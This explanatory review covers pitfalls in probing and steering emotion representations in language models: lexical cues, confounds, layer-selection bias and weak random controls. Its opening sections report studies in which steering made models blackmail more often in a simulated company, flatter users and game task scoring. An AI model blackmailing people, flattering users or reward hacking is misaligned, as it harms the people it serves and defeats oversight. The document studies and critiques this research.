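# Confounds and illusions in probing and steering emotion in language models

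## What do probing and steering for emotion involve, and what could each show?

Probing and steering are two techniques for studying what happens inside a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use a probe to read a property, here an emotion such as anger or fear, from the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. In steering, they change those numbers while the model runs to see how its output changes. In 2026 many research groups used both techniques to study emotion. Some wanted to know how models handle emotional language. Others were concerned with safety, because steering for an emotion can make a model cheat or threaten more often. Still others wondered whether AI systems might have a welfare of their own.

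Both techniques are simple to run, but their results are easy to misread. A probe for anger may be detecting the word "furious", or just the length of the angry texts. A steered model may behave strangely because the intervention disrupted it in ways unrelated to emotion.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, at each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, has 46 layers, and each activation contains 4,608 numbers. Each layer computes its result from a running activation called the residual stream, then adds that result back to the stream. The model uses the residual stream after the last layer to predict the next token.

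A list of 4,608 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of the same length. An emotion direction is one that researchers take to stand for an emotion concept, so that activations lie further along it when a text carries more of that emotion. To measure how far an activation h reaches along a direction v, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the length of v:

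score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

This is the projection of h onto v. Treating an emotion as a direction is a working assumption. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that fear is better described as a region of the space, with characteristic routes in and out, than as a fixed vector.

### The main studies

Most later work starts from a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which Sofroniew and colleagues derived directions for 171 emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, the study showed that these directions affected the model's preferences, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing it). Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, add that steering toward "desperate"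 and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22 to 72 percent, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders have repeated the procedure on open models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found much the same arrangement of the 171 directions in Gemma 2 27B. The main axis again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original. Hollowell did no steering. The open project *Gemotions* steered a Gemma 4 model, but the blackmail rate ranged only from 82 to 91 percent, compared with 86 percent without steering. With 100 trials per condition, these differences are too small to distinguish firmly from chance.

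Michael Keeman, a clinical psychologist, asked whether such findings hold when the text contains no emotional vocabulary. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman gave six models 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions through the situation alone, along with 96 matched neutral texts. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) describes a later collection that enlarged the set to 480 items.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their 200 core sentences fall into five categories of pain (physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive) and five controls (fear, negative emotion, bad events in the world, bodily sensation without pain, and neutral statements). They then added the direction to models as they ran and recorded what the models wrote and chose, including harmful choices.

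### The recipe

These studies build their directions in nearly the same way. Anthropic's version, as Hollowell reconstructs it, runs as follows.

1. Write texts for each emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve stories for every pairing of 100 topics with 171 emotions, 205,200 in all, under a ban on the emotion's own name. Because every emotion gets the same topics, no emotion should become tied to one subject.
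2. Run each story through the model and record the activations at one layer, about two-thirds of the way up. Average them over the story's tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be established, and then over all stories for that emotion. Call the result μ for that emotion.
3. Subtract a comparison mean. Anthropic used the average over all 171 emotions, so that v = μ(anger) − μ(all). Whatever the stories have in common, such as being English fiction in Claude's manner, cancels out. This is the difference of means.
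4. Remove neutral components. Collect activations on unemotional dialogues, find the main axes along which those vary (enough of them to cover half the variance), and delete from v the part that lies along them. On Gemma this took away 18 percent of the variance in the raw directions.

Researchers differ in what they subtract, and some of these differences matter more than others. Khan and colleagues, working with eight emotions, subtracted the mean of the other seven instead of the mean of all eight. This makes the resulting direction 8/7 times as long but doesn't change where it points. Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted the pooled mean of their five controls. Two of those controls are fear and negative emotion, so the subtraction pushes the pain direction away from both. Its cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) was 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with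 negative emotion. When the same team used neutral sentences as the baseline for every direction, the figures rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The second calculation used the same sentences about pain and all but two of the same models. How distinct pain looks from other bad states therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

Researchers can use the direction v to read a model's activations (probing) or to change them (steering). In probing, they project new activations onto v and check whether the scores separate texts with the emotion from texts without it. A probe can also be a small classifier that learns its own weights from labelled examples. A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random text with the emotion scores higher than a random text without it; guessing gives 0.5.

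In steering, the researcher adds the direction to the residual stream as the model reads or writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the steering strength, which is easiest to compare across studies as a fraction of the activation's length. That fraction varies widely. Khan and colleagues added vectors 1, 2.5 and 5 percent as long as the activation. Tagliabue and colleagues took their direction from a layer near the top of the network, but there the vector was only a tenth as long as the activation and had too little effect. They instead steered each model at a much lower layer, where the vector at α = 1 was about 60 percent as long as the activation.

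Ablation works the other way round. It deletes from h whatever part lies along v, and so tests what the model does without it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model's activations had only two entries. One rises with the anger in a text and the other with its length, though the researcher does not know this. The researcher collects angry texts and calm ones, and the angry ones happen to run longer because angry people list their grievances. With invented numbers, the angry texts average (5, 4) and the calm ones (1, 1). The difference of means is

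v = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3)

It has magnitude 5, so the projection of any text is 0.8 × anger + 0.6 × length. Length accounts for more than a third of the direction, measured by squared magnitude. The cut-off halfway between the two averages is 3.9.

| Text | Anger entry | Length entry | Score | Verdict at 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average angry text | 5 | 4 | 6.4 | angry |
| Average calm text | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | calm |
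| Long calm text | 1 | 6 | 4.4 | angry (wrong) |
| Short angry text | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | calm (wrong) |

If the collected texts lie close to their averages, the probe sorts them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Length is a confound here because it varies with the emotion and could explain the result instead. Testing on held-out texts does not expose this problem, since the held-out angry texts are longer too. Only texts that break the link between anger and length, like those in the last two rows, reveal it.

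Steering with v has the same flaw. Adding all of v to the average calm activation moves it from (1, 1) to (5, 4), so the model receives three units of "length" along with four units of anger. If it then rambles and makes threats, we can't tell which component was responsible. Repeating the experiment with a random vector of equal magnitude wouldn't help much. In a space of 4,608 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1.5 percent of its magnitude along any one axis, whereas v in this example has 60 percent along the "length" axis. This control can show that the effect doesn't come from adding just any vector of that magnitude, but it can't show which component of v caused the effect.

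Neutral-component removal is meant for this situation, and it works if the neutral texts vary mainly in length. Their main axis is then (0, 1), and deleting it from v leaves (4, 0), which is pure anger. But suppose the longer neutral texts are also slightly more heated, so that their main axis is (0.6, 0.8). The part of v along that axis is 4.8 units long, and deleting it leaves (1.12, −0.84). This removes nearly three-quarters of the anger component and leaves a direction that points towards shorter texts. Khan and colleagues were similarly concerned that cleaning may remove part of what they wanted to measure, so they kept raw and cleaned directions as separate conditions. In their tests, cleaning improved the recognition of emotions but did not consistently help to predict whether a text was positive or negative.

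### Five claims of rising strength

"The model represents anger" can mean at least five things.

1. The label is decodable: activations on angry texts differ enough from others for a probe to tell them apart.
2. The representation goes beyond words: the difference remains when no single word gives the anger away.
3. It is specific: it marks anger, and not just unpleasantness, intensity or the kind of situation in which people get angry.
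4. The model uses it: the representation helps to produce the model's behaviour.
5. It concerns the model's own state, as opposed to that of a character, a user or whoever happens to be speaking.

These claims are ordered by ambition, but that doesn't mean one implies another. For example, a model could use a direction even though it tracks only the word "furious" and nothing beyond it. Keeman raises this issue about Anthropic's result that steering with "desperate" increases reward hacking, since the vector might act on a representation of desperation, on the neighbourhood of the word, or on both.

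Decodability requires the least evidence, only an above-chance score on texts not used to build the probe, and it also shows the least about the model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something, and carrying information about that thing is only one of them. A map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink to someone using it to find a street. Because activations are so large, a probe can read a great deal from them that the model may never act on.

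Testing whether a probe detects more than emotion words requires texts that convey an emotion without naming it. In one of Keeman's contrastive pairs, a father finds that his brother has emptied the daughter's college fund. In the matched neutral text, the same father looks over the same papers and the fund has grown. Neither text names an emotion, so emotion keywords cannot explain a difference in the activations, although the words describing the events still differ. On such texts, Keeman's probes still separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly, but lost a little accuracy in identifying the emotion.

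Showing that a direction is specific to one emotion requires controls that share everything with the target except the emotion, and the list of possible controls is open-ended. Tagliabue and colleagues controlled for fear, general negativity and bodily sensation. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes a rival explanation that such controls would miss. Instead of emotions, the model may represent situations, such as that of an agent running out of options under pressure, which people describe as "desperate". A direction built from stories about desperation would then pick up the situation, and both explanations would predict most of the published results. Deciding between them requires cases where the situation occurs without the emotion, or the emotion without the situation, rather than more stories of the same sort.

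Even an accurate probe cannot establish on its own that a model uses the information the probe reads. Herrmann and Levinstein set out comparable conditions for beliefs in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and treat use as a requirement separate from accuracy. Two experiments on affect show why. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a probe that told angry, happy and surprised speech apart in a speech model with 66 to 68 percent accuracy, where chance is 33 percent, but the steering directions for those three emotions were nearly alike. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) describes directions for empathy that a probe could read in three models. Adding them raised an automated score for emotional response by about 26, 8 and 4 percent of the gap between emotional and neutral text in the three models.

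A successful steering experiment shows that the model responds to an added vector, but not whether it relies on that direction when it processes ordinary text. Ablation, which removes the direction, tests this more directly, provided that removing an equally large random component does less damage. The change in behaviour should also fit what the direction supposedly represents. Yetman counts a system as exploiting information only if it meets this condition. Zare judges that Anthropic's interventions establish causal influence but not the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that mark an emotion.

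The claim about the model's own state is the hardest to test, because a model has to represent fear to write a frightened character or answer a frightened user. According to Peiris's account of the Anthropic study, the same emotion representation activates whether the situation is a fictional character's, the user's or the model's, and it follows the current passage instead of persisting as a mood. Zare adds that the model tracks the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The present speaker in a chat is often the assistant, but the representation would apply equally to anyone whose turn it was.

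An obvious test is to keep the words fixed and change only who suffers. Tagliabue and colleagues report that their pain direction responds to harm aimed at the model and not to a user's suffering, but Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found that the result depends on the layer. Ferrara also asked the model directly after adding the pain direction. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials, although a probe on the same activations distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with at least 98 percent accuracy. After a little training, the model correctly reported the injected state on every emotional condition in the held-out tasks. The activations therefore contained the information, and the model could learn to report it. This does not show that the state was the model's own, because a model can presumably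 learn to report many signals that are readable in its activations.

### Emotion concepts and feeling

Goldenberg and Gross, both psychologists, doubt that Anthropic's directions amount to emotions even in a functional sense. Many brain imaging studies have failed to find a consistent signature for each human emotion, and fear looks different from person to person and from one occasion to the next. But in Claude, each emotion appears to have one stable direction. They think such a direction resembles a learned concept of fear more than an episode of fear. They consider another objection arguably more important. Fear in an animal narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the threat lasts, and they see no such reorganization of processing in Claude.

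The contrast in uniformity is less certain than it sounds, because the recipe averages over about 1,200 stories per emotion and returns a single direction however widely the individual stories scatter around it. Comparing Claude with the brain would require measuring that scatter. The point about concepts does not depend on this comparison, because stories about fear are a good source for a concept of fear and the recipe does not require the model to be afraid.

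None of this evidence settles whether a model feels anything. Zare distinguishes what a state is like for the system from what it does and how it relates to other states, and probing and steering address only the last two. Goldenberg and Gross report that the Anthropic team speaks of "functional emotions" and does not claim that Claude feels them. Tagliabue and colleagues say they have not shown that their pain axis is consciously experienced, and they acknowledge that steering along it may simply make the model play a character in pain.

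## Can a probe succeed by chance or through the analyst's choices?

A probe can reach a high score even if the model represents no emotion. Activations hold so many numbers that a classifier can usually find some combination that fits the labels, whatever the labels are. The researcher also decides which layer to report, how many comparisons to run and how many texts to collect. Making these decisions poorly can make noise look like a finding or hide a real effect.

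### Why perfect separation is cheap

If three points that are not all on one line are each labelled A or B at random, a straight line can always separate the As from the Bs. With the four corners of a square, this fails for 2 of the 16 possible labellings, the ones in which neighbouring corners always differ.

The same holds in more dimensions. A flat boundary can split N points in d dimensions under any labelling, provided that N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no point lies in the flat space that the others span). The reason is that a linear probe has d weights w and one threshold b. To fit the labels y exactly, it must solve one equation for each text,

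w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ

which makes N equations in d + 1 unknowns. With at least as many unknowns as equations, a solution exists for any labels.

Keeman's early collection has 192 texts, and the smallest models in that study have activations with 2,048 entries. A linear probe could therefore separate the texts perfectly even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. The same is true of the later set of 480 texts. For larger collections, a theorem of Thomas Cover, explained in the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), gives the fraction of labellings that are separable. In 2,048 dimensions, half of all labellings are still separable with 4,098 texts.

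Real activations are not guaranteed to be in general position, but they often behave as if they were. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear classifier fitted the training labels without error in 152 of 168 cases, covering six text datasets at 28 layers each. Those labels were real, which made them easier to fit than random ones. Still, a perfect training score is poor evidence when such scores are this common.

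A difference of means can also separate texts by chance, because each text contributes to the average against which it is later scored. The problem is milder than for a probe that searches for a boundary. If activations were 2,048 independent random numbers, a direction built from 100 texts of each kind would separate those same texts with an AUROC above 0.999. Real activations vary mostly along a few axes, which weakens this effect. In one of the two models that Khan and colleagues used, a single axis accounted for 99.7 percent of the variance among neutral texts. The effect was small for Tagliabue and colleagues, whose pain direction scored 0.93 to 1.00 on the sentences used to build it and 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences left out.

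### What held-out texts repair

The standard remedy is to score the probe on texts that were not used to build it. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the texts into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been scored. A probe trained on coin-toss labels then gets an AUROC of about 0.5, however well it fitted its training texts. Keeman used this procedure, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain the near-perfect detection scores on texts without emotion words.

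Researchers can check the whole procedure by shuffling the training labels and running it again. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a test of whether the score depends on the link between labels and activations rather than on the balance of the labels or the fitting procedure. When texts are related, a test text may have a near-copy in the training set, so *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses folds that account for the pairing of texts.

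A held-out score above chance is still weak evidence for a probe. Khan and colleagues trained sentiment probes on projections onto seven random dimensions and got AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.87 to 0.96 for their emotion directions. Almost any projection of the activations carries some information about sentiment, so an AUROC of 0.5 is the wrong baseline.

Sometimes the language model itself adds little to a probe's success. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, sorted texts into ten emotions with 63.6 percent accuracy, where chance is 10 percent. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6 percent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) built a pain direction from fixed word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every sentence. This direction separated unseen pain sentences from everyday statements with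 an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. Testing on held-out texts rules out memorisation, but not cues that the training and test texts share, such as text length in the earlier worked example.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself, using the activations only to look up which word it is dealing with. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their real task was to label words by part of speech, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might carry tag 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can apply these tags in new sentences, but only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined

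selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Their accuracy on parts of speech was nearly equal, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also changed which one looked best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

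A control task must keep each word's random tag fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a control task simply as random labels on the inputs. If each text gets its own random label, a probe can't learn anything that carries over to new texts. Its control score on held-out texts then stays at chance however powerful the probe is, and selectivity adds no information beyond accuracy.

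A useful control for emotion would need labels that depend on some feature of the texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for a model's intermediate reasoning states, because a probe might infer a state's label from its position in the chain. The control assigns a random label to each position, and selectivity is the difference between the probe's AUROC on the real labels and its AUROC on the random ones. An emotion study could instead assign a random label to each topic, such as bereavement or dismissal from work, and measure how well the probe learns those labels.

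Low selectivity does not prove that a probe's accuracy comes entirely from its own learning, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74 percent accuracy on a random-tag control for a method that was highly selective in the paper's other tests. The control is valid only if the activations contain nothing that helps predict random tags, but they contain the identity of the word, which is almost all a probe needs to look up the word's assigned tag.

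### Information the model does not use

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues gave the classic demonstration that a model need not use what a probe can read. They studied BERT, a Google model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until no probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

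Removing information about detailed parts of speech cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 12 percent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56 percent. A probe could tell where phrases began with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94 percent. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy, although six cases are too few to exclude a sizeable correlation.

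The deletion method itself removed too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the tests, and in two of them random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion. For grammatical relations the method used 779 projections, but BERT's activations have only 768 entries, so the same number of random projections removes practically everything. Deleting one difference of means per class worked better. It removed 41 directions and lowered accuracy from 94 to 79 percent, while removing 41 random directions did almost no damage.

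### Choosing the layer

A model has dozens of layers, and the best layer's score is biased upwards if the analyst uses the same texts to choose the layer and to measure its accuracy. Suppose no layer contains information about emotion. On 192 test texts, half of them emotional, the accuracy at one layer would scatter around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The best of 16 independent layers would average about 56 percent, and the best of 42 about 58. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real bias is smaller. But it still grows with the number of layers, so it can be mistaken for a benefit of model size.

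Nested cross-validation removes the bias:

1. Set one part of the texts aside.
2. Run a separate cross-validation on the remaining texts and pick the layer that scores best there.
3. Train a probe at that layer on the remaining texts, and score it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the scores.

It is fine for the chosen layer to differ between rounds, because the average measures the whole procedure rather than a particular layer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler, related method, picking the layer for each test fold by its scores on the other folds. The peak score exceeded this score by 0.001 to 0.019. That difference hardly matters for a probe far above chance, but it matters when two conditions differ by a point or two.

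The emotion studies handled the choice in different ways:

| Study | Rule for choosing the layer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeman | Highest five-fold score | Peak scores may be slightly too high |
| Tagliabue and colleagues | Best cross-validated separation of pain from controls, with another rule for steering | Reading and steering take place at different layers |
| Khan and colleagues | Best emotion recognition on validation texts, averaged over three neighbouring layers | Sentiment labels could not influence the choice |
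| Bollepally and colleagues | Best cross-validated accuracy within the training texts | The final test texts stay untouched |
| Ferrara | No single choice for the perspective tests: direction rebuilt at every layer | Dependence on the layer is visible |

The bias probably shrinks one of Keeman's main results, the drop in score when emotion words are removed. Picking the best layer can barely raise the scores on texts with emotion words, which are already 0.999 or 1.000, but it can do more to raise the scores of 0.93 to 0.99 on texts without them. The true drop may therefore be slightly larger than the reported 1 to 7 percent.

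Bollepally and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 65.6 percent in cross-validation to 63.6 percent on the final test. With 800 test texts, this drop is within ordinary sampling error. Ferrara's approach takes more work but is more informative. First-person pain registered more strongly than third-person pain at 62 of 64 layers in the largest model, so that result does not depend on a lucky choice of layer, unlike the response to harm aimed at the model.

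### How many random controls are enough?

Researchers often compare an emotion direction with random directions, or a probe with copies trained on shuffled labels. The simplest test ranks the real result among the controls. If only chance were at work, the real result would be equally likely to take any rank, so with m controls it would come first with probability

p = 1 / (m + 1)

A test that compares a result with N shuffled runs or random directions cannot give a p-value below 1/(N + 1), however large the result. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a probe that beat all 200 of its shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. Khan and colleagues used 50 random directions in steering, for which the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

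That is enough for one comparison at the usual 0.05 threshold, but not for several. With eight comparisons, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by eight, to 0.00625. Reaching that takes at least 159 controls, because m + 1 must be at least 160. Holm's method uses looser thresholds for the later comparisons, but it also requires the smallest p-value to pass 0.00625. With 50 controls per comparison, an emotion direction could beat every control in all eight comparisons without any result being significant. Testing all 171 of Anthropic's emotion directions this way would require at least 3,419 controls for each.

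Khan and colleagues ran eight comparisons with 50 random controls each to test whether deleting emotion directions harms sentiment classification. They avoided the limit by using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing texts and controls, in this case 50,000 times, to measure how much the result varies. Their smallest p-value after Holm's correction was 0.0008. This figure is reliable only if the 50 controls are a fair sample of all possible ones, and more resampling cannot make up for a poor sample. The choice of procedure also affected the conclusion. For the larger model's results on tweets, the corrected p-values were 0.042 and 0.048, just under the threshold, but confidence intervals adjusted for eight comparisons included zero.

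### When the sample is too small

Too little data can also hide a real effect. Keeman tested whether texts that share an emotion but not a topic have similar activations. If they do, grief over a death should resemble grief over a ruined career more than it resembles rage. Keeman calculated the average cosine similarity within an emotion minus the average across emotions. Simulations showed that, with four texts for each pairing of emotion and topic, this gap had to be at least 0.009 to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Most observed gaps were between 0.001 and 0.005, which gave them roughly a 20 to 40 percent chance of detection.

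None of the 48 tests (eight emotions in six models) was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two strongest results, both for grief, had uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.006. Keeman treats these two as hints, and rightly says that the null results are not evidence that there is no effect. But the null results don't support the emotion interpretation either, so this test leaves open whether the activations are organised by emotion or by topic.

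Keeman estimated that a properly powered test would need about three times as many texts. The later collection, which Keeman presents partly as an answer to this problem, has 192 emotional texts, only twice as many as before. It covers six topics instead of three but still has four texts for each pairing. The smallest detectable gap usually shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. If that holds here, doubling the collection lowers it from 0.009 to about 0.006, which is still larger than most of the gaps observed.

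## Do the probes detect emotion or only emotional words?

A probe that scores "I am furious" as angry may be detecting anger or only the word "furious". Testing the probe on held-out texts cannot distinguish these possibilities if those texts also contain words like "furious", "livid" and "outraged". Each of these words is a lexical cue, meaning that its presence alone reveals the label. Collections of emotional text contain many such cues because people who describe a time when they were angry usually say that they were angry.

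### Removing the emotion words

Keeman tested this in *Whether, Not Which* on three open models: Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Keeman used both the base version of each, which only continues text, and the instruct version, which has further training to follow requests. One set of 80 texts, ten for each of eight emotions, came from a public dataset and contained phrases like "I was devastated". The other set was Keeman's own 96 scenes and their 96 neutral counterparts. The scenes contain no emotion words, sentimental phrases or descriptions of what a character feels. In one grief scene, a woman sits at a kitchen table set for two, with cold coffee, one untouched plate, and a man's photo and a small urn across from her.

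Keeman put each text into a prompt that gives two worked examples and then asks for the text's emotion, and read the activation at the colon just before the answer. Leaving out the examples made almost no difference in the one model where Keeman tried it.

Probes told the emotional scenes from the neutral texts with an AUROC of 1.000 in five models and 0.999 in the sixth. They reached this ceiling early, between 9 and 38 percent of the way up the network. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder without emotion words:

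| Model | With emotion words | Without emotion words | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
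| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

(Keeman gives a chance level of 12.5 percent for these AUROCs, but that is chance accuracy for eight classes.) Values fall by 5 to 7 percent from the first column to the second in the 1B models, and by 1 to 2 percent in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that models detect that something emotional is happening without needing emotion words, but use those words as a shortcut to identify which emotion it is.

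The fourth column is the best evidence that the probes don't just spot emotion words. A probe that had learned only the names of emotions couldn't classify texts that never use them, yet these probes scored 0.81 to 0.94 on such texts. Transfer in the opposite direction worked better in every model. Keeman attributes this to probes trained on texts with emotion words relying partly on those words, which the scenes lack.

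The fall of 1 to 7 percent is harder to interpret, because the two sets differ in more than their emotion words. Many contributors wrote the first set, and one psychologist wrote the second. Only the second spreads each emotion over three topics, which makes topic less useful for predicting the emotion. Some of the fall may therefore come from the stricter design. A cleaner test would be to put an emotion word back into each scene and measure how much the score rises.

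Keeman also found that in four of the six models, activations clustered more strongly by which set a text came from than by which emotion it conveyed. The clustering was weak either way, but it suggests that a text's style accounts for more of how the activations are arranged than its emotion does, even where a probe can detect the emotion almost perfectly.

Disabling parts of the network gave more consistent results. In Llama 1B instruct, only one of the 16 attention layers, which move information between tokens, reduced accuracy on texts with emotion words by more than 20 percent when disabled. On the scenes without emotion words, 12 of the 16 did. This fits the idea that an emotion word lets a small model skip work that it must otherwise spread over many layers. The larger models had few such critical layers for either set of texts.

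A further experiment is less convincing. Keeman used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on scenes without them. When the two texts had different emotions, all 17 attempts succeeded. Keeman infers that the copied activation carried a general signal that something emotional was happening, which helped the model classify the scene correctly. However, the paper defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text, so these successes would mean that the patch carried a specific emotion. In Llama 8B, patching worked best at the 26th of 32 layers, where the activation may already contain the answer that the model is about to give.

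### Vivid scenes with nothing at stake

Keeman's emotional scenes are richer in sensory detail than their neutral counterparts, so a probe that detected only vivid writing could also have told them apart. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 detailed but unemotional texts about subjects such as watchmaking, cave formations and morning markets. In Llama 1B instruct, the probe gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. It classified none of the 24 as emotional, and the highest score was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

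The contrast between 0.04 and 0.999 looks larger than it should because Keeman trained this probe on all 192 original texts, so 0.999 is only a training score. The 0.04 comes from new texts and is informative by itself, since a probe that detected vividness would have given them high scores.

But the vivid texts were designed to exclude human stakes, conflict, danger and urgency as well as emotion. The matched neutral texts include people but have little drama. A probe that responds to momentous things happening to people would therefore pass both checks. Such a probe would fit Peiris's proposal that models represent situations instead of emotions.

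### A matched pair from AIPsy-Affect

The later collection, AIPsy-Affect, tightens the design. It has 192 emotional scenes and 192 neutral counterparts, covering every combination of eight emotions with six topics, such as financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. Another 48 scenes convey the same emotions at moderate intensity, and 48 vivid texts without emotion extend the earlier check. Keeman wrote each neutral text by keeping the people, objects, setting and approximate length of an emotional scene and replacing whatever made it emotional with something routine. The pair about the college fund, mentioned earlier, shows how this works:

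| Element | Rage scene | Neutral counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The papers | On the floor, where the father threw them | On the table, where he sorted them |
| The fund | Nothing left | Up four percent over the quarter |
| The brother's part | Six withdrawals in nine months, each just under the reporting limit | Co-signed the account, which has had six automatic deposits in nine months |
| The latest transaction | The week he sat at this table and urged the father to save more | The week the two met for dinner |
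| The ending | The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again | He picks up his phone to look at the account, then updates a spreadsheet |
| Length | 82 words in eight sentences | 81 words in six sentences |

A reader can easily recognise the father's rage, although the scene never mentions it. The pair also controls for subject matter, because both versions are about a family and its savings. But their vocabulary differs, since the rage scene mentions throwing, a zero balance and withdrawals, while the other mentions sorting, growth and deposits. A program that counts words could learn from many such pairs that words for loss and damage go with the emotional version. The rage scene also ends in three very short sentences, while the other has one long sentence there.

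Keeman identifies some weaknesses in the collection. Scenes of loathing may contain dehumanising phrases, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", which often appear near expressions of disgust in ordinary text. Scenes of admiration and amazement may simply be more interesting than their neutral versions. One psychologist wrote all the texts, and no independent panel of readers confirmed that the scenes convey the intended emotions.

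Anthropic's stories for Claude already avoided the emotion's own name, so Keeman goes a little too far in saying that the collections in common use, including synthetic emotion stories, all mark the emotion with words. In *Reading Between The Lines*, a study of simulated witnesses for training lawyers, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same method, banning the emotion word and its direct synonyms. They built directions for 23 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on 40 new stories per emotion. The correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th by chance.

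That result shows a direction can detect emotion in stories that don't name it. But the language model that wrote the stories was prompted to convey the emotion through body language, physical sensations and tone of voice, and the test stories came from the same kind of prompt. Clenched fists and trembling hands reveal an emotion almost as clearly as the words "angry" and "afraid". Keeman's rule against describing inner states removes some of these cues, but not the words that describe what has happened.

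### Words that give the emotion away without naming it

Keeman checked AIPsy-Affect with VADER, a program that scores text by looking up each word in a list of positive and negative words and applying a few rules. The emotional scenes scored significantly more negative than the neutral ones, with p = 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁰. The p-value says that the difference is very unlikely to be chance, but not how large it is. The underlying test, the Mann–Whitney test, gives a statistic U that converts directly into an AUROC when divided by the number of possible pairs:

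U / (192 × 192) = 11,500.5 / 36,864 = 0.31

The emotional text therefore had the more positive score in 31 percent of pairs and the more negative score in 69 percent, counting ties as half. Using VADER to pick the more negative text as the emotional one would give an AUROC of 0.69, without any training on these texts. A small transformer trained on Reddit comments, which reads words in context, reaches 0.73 by the same calculation, only slightly better than VADER's word list.

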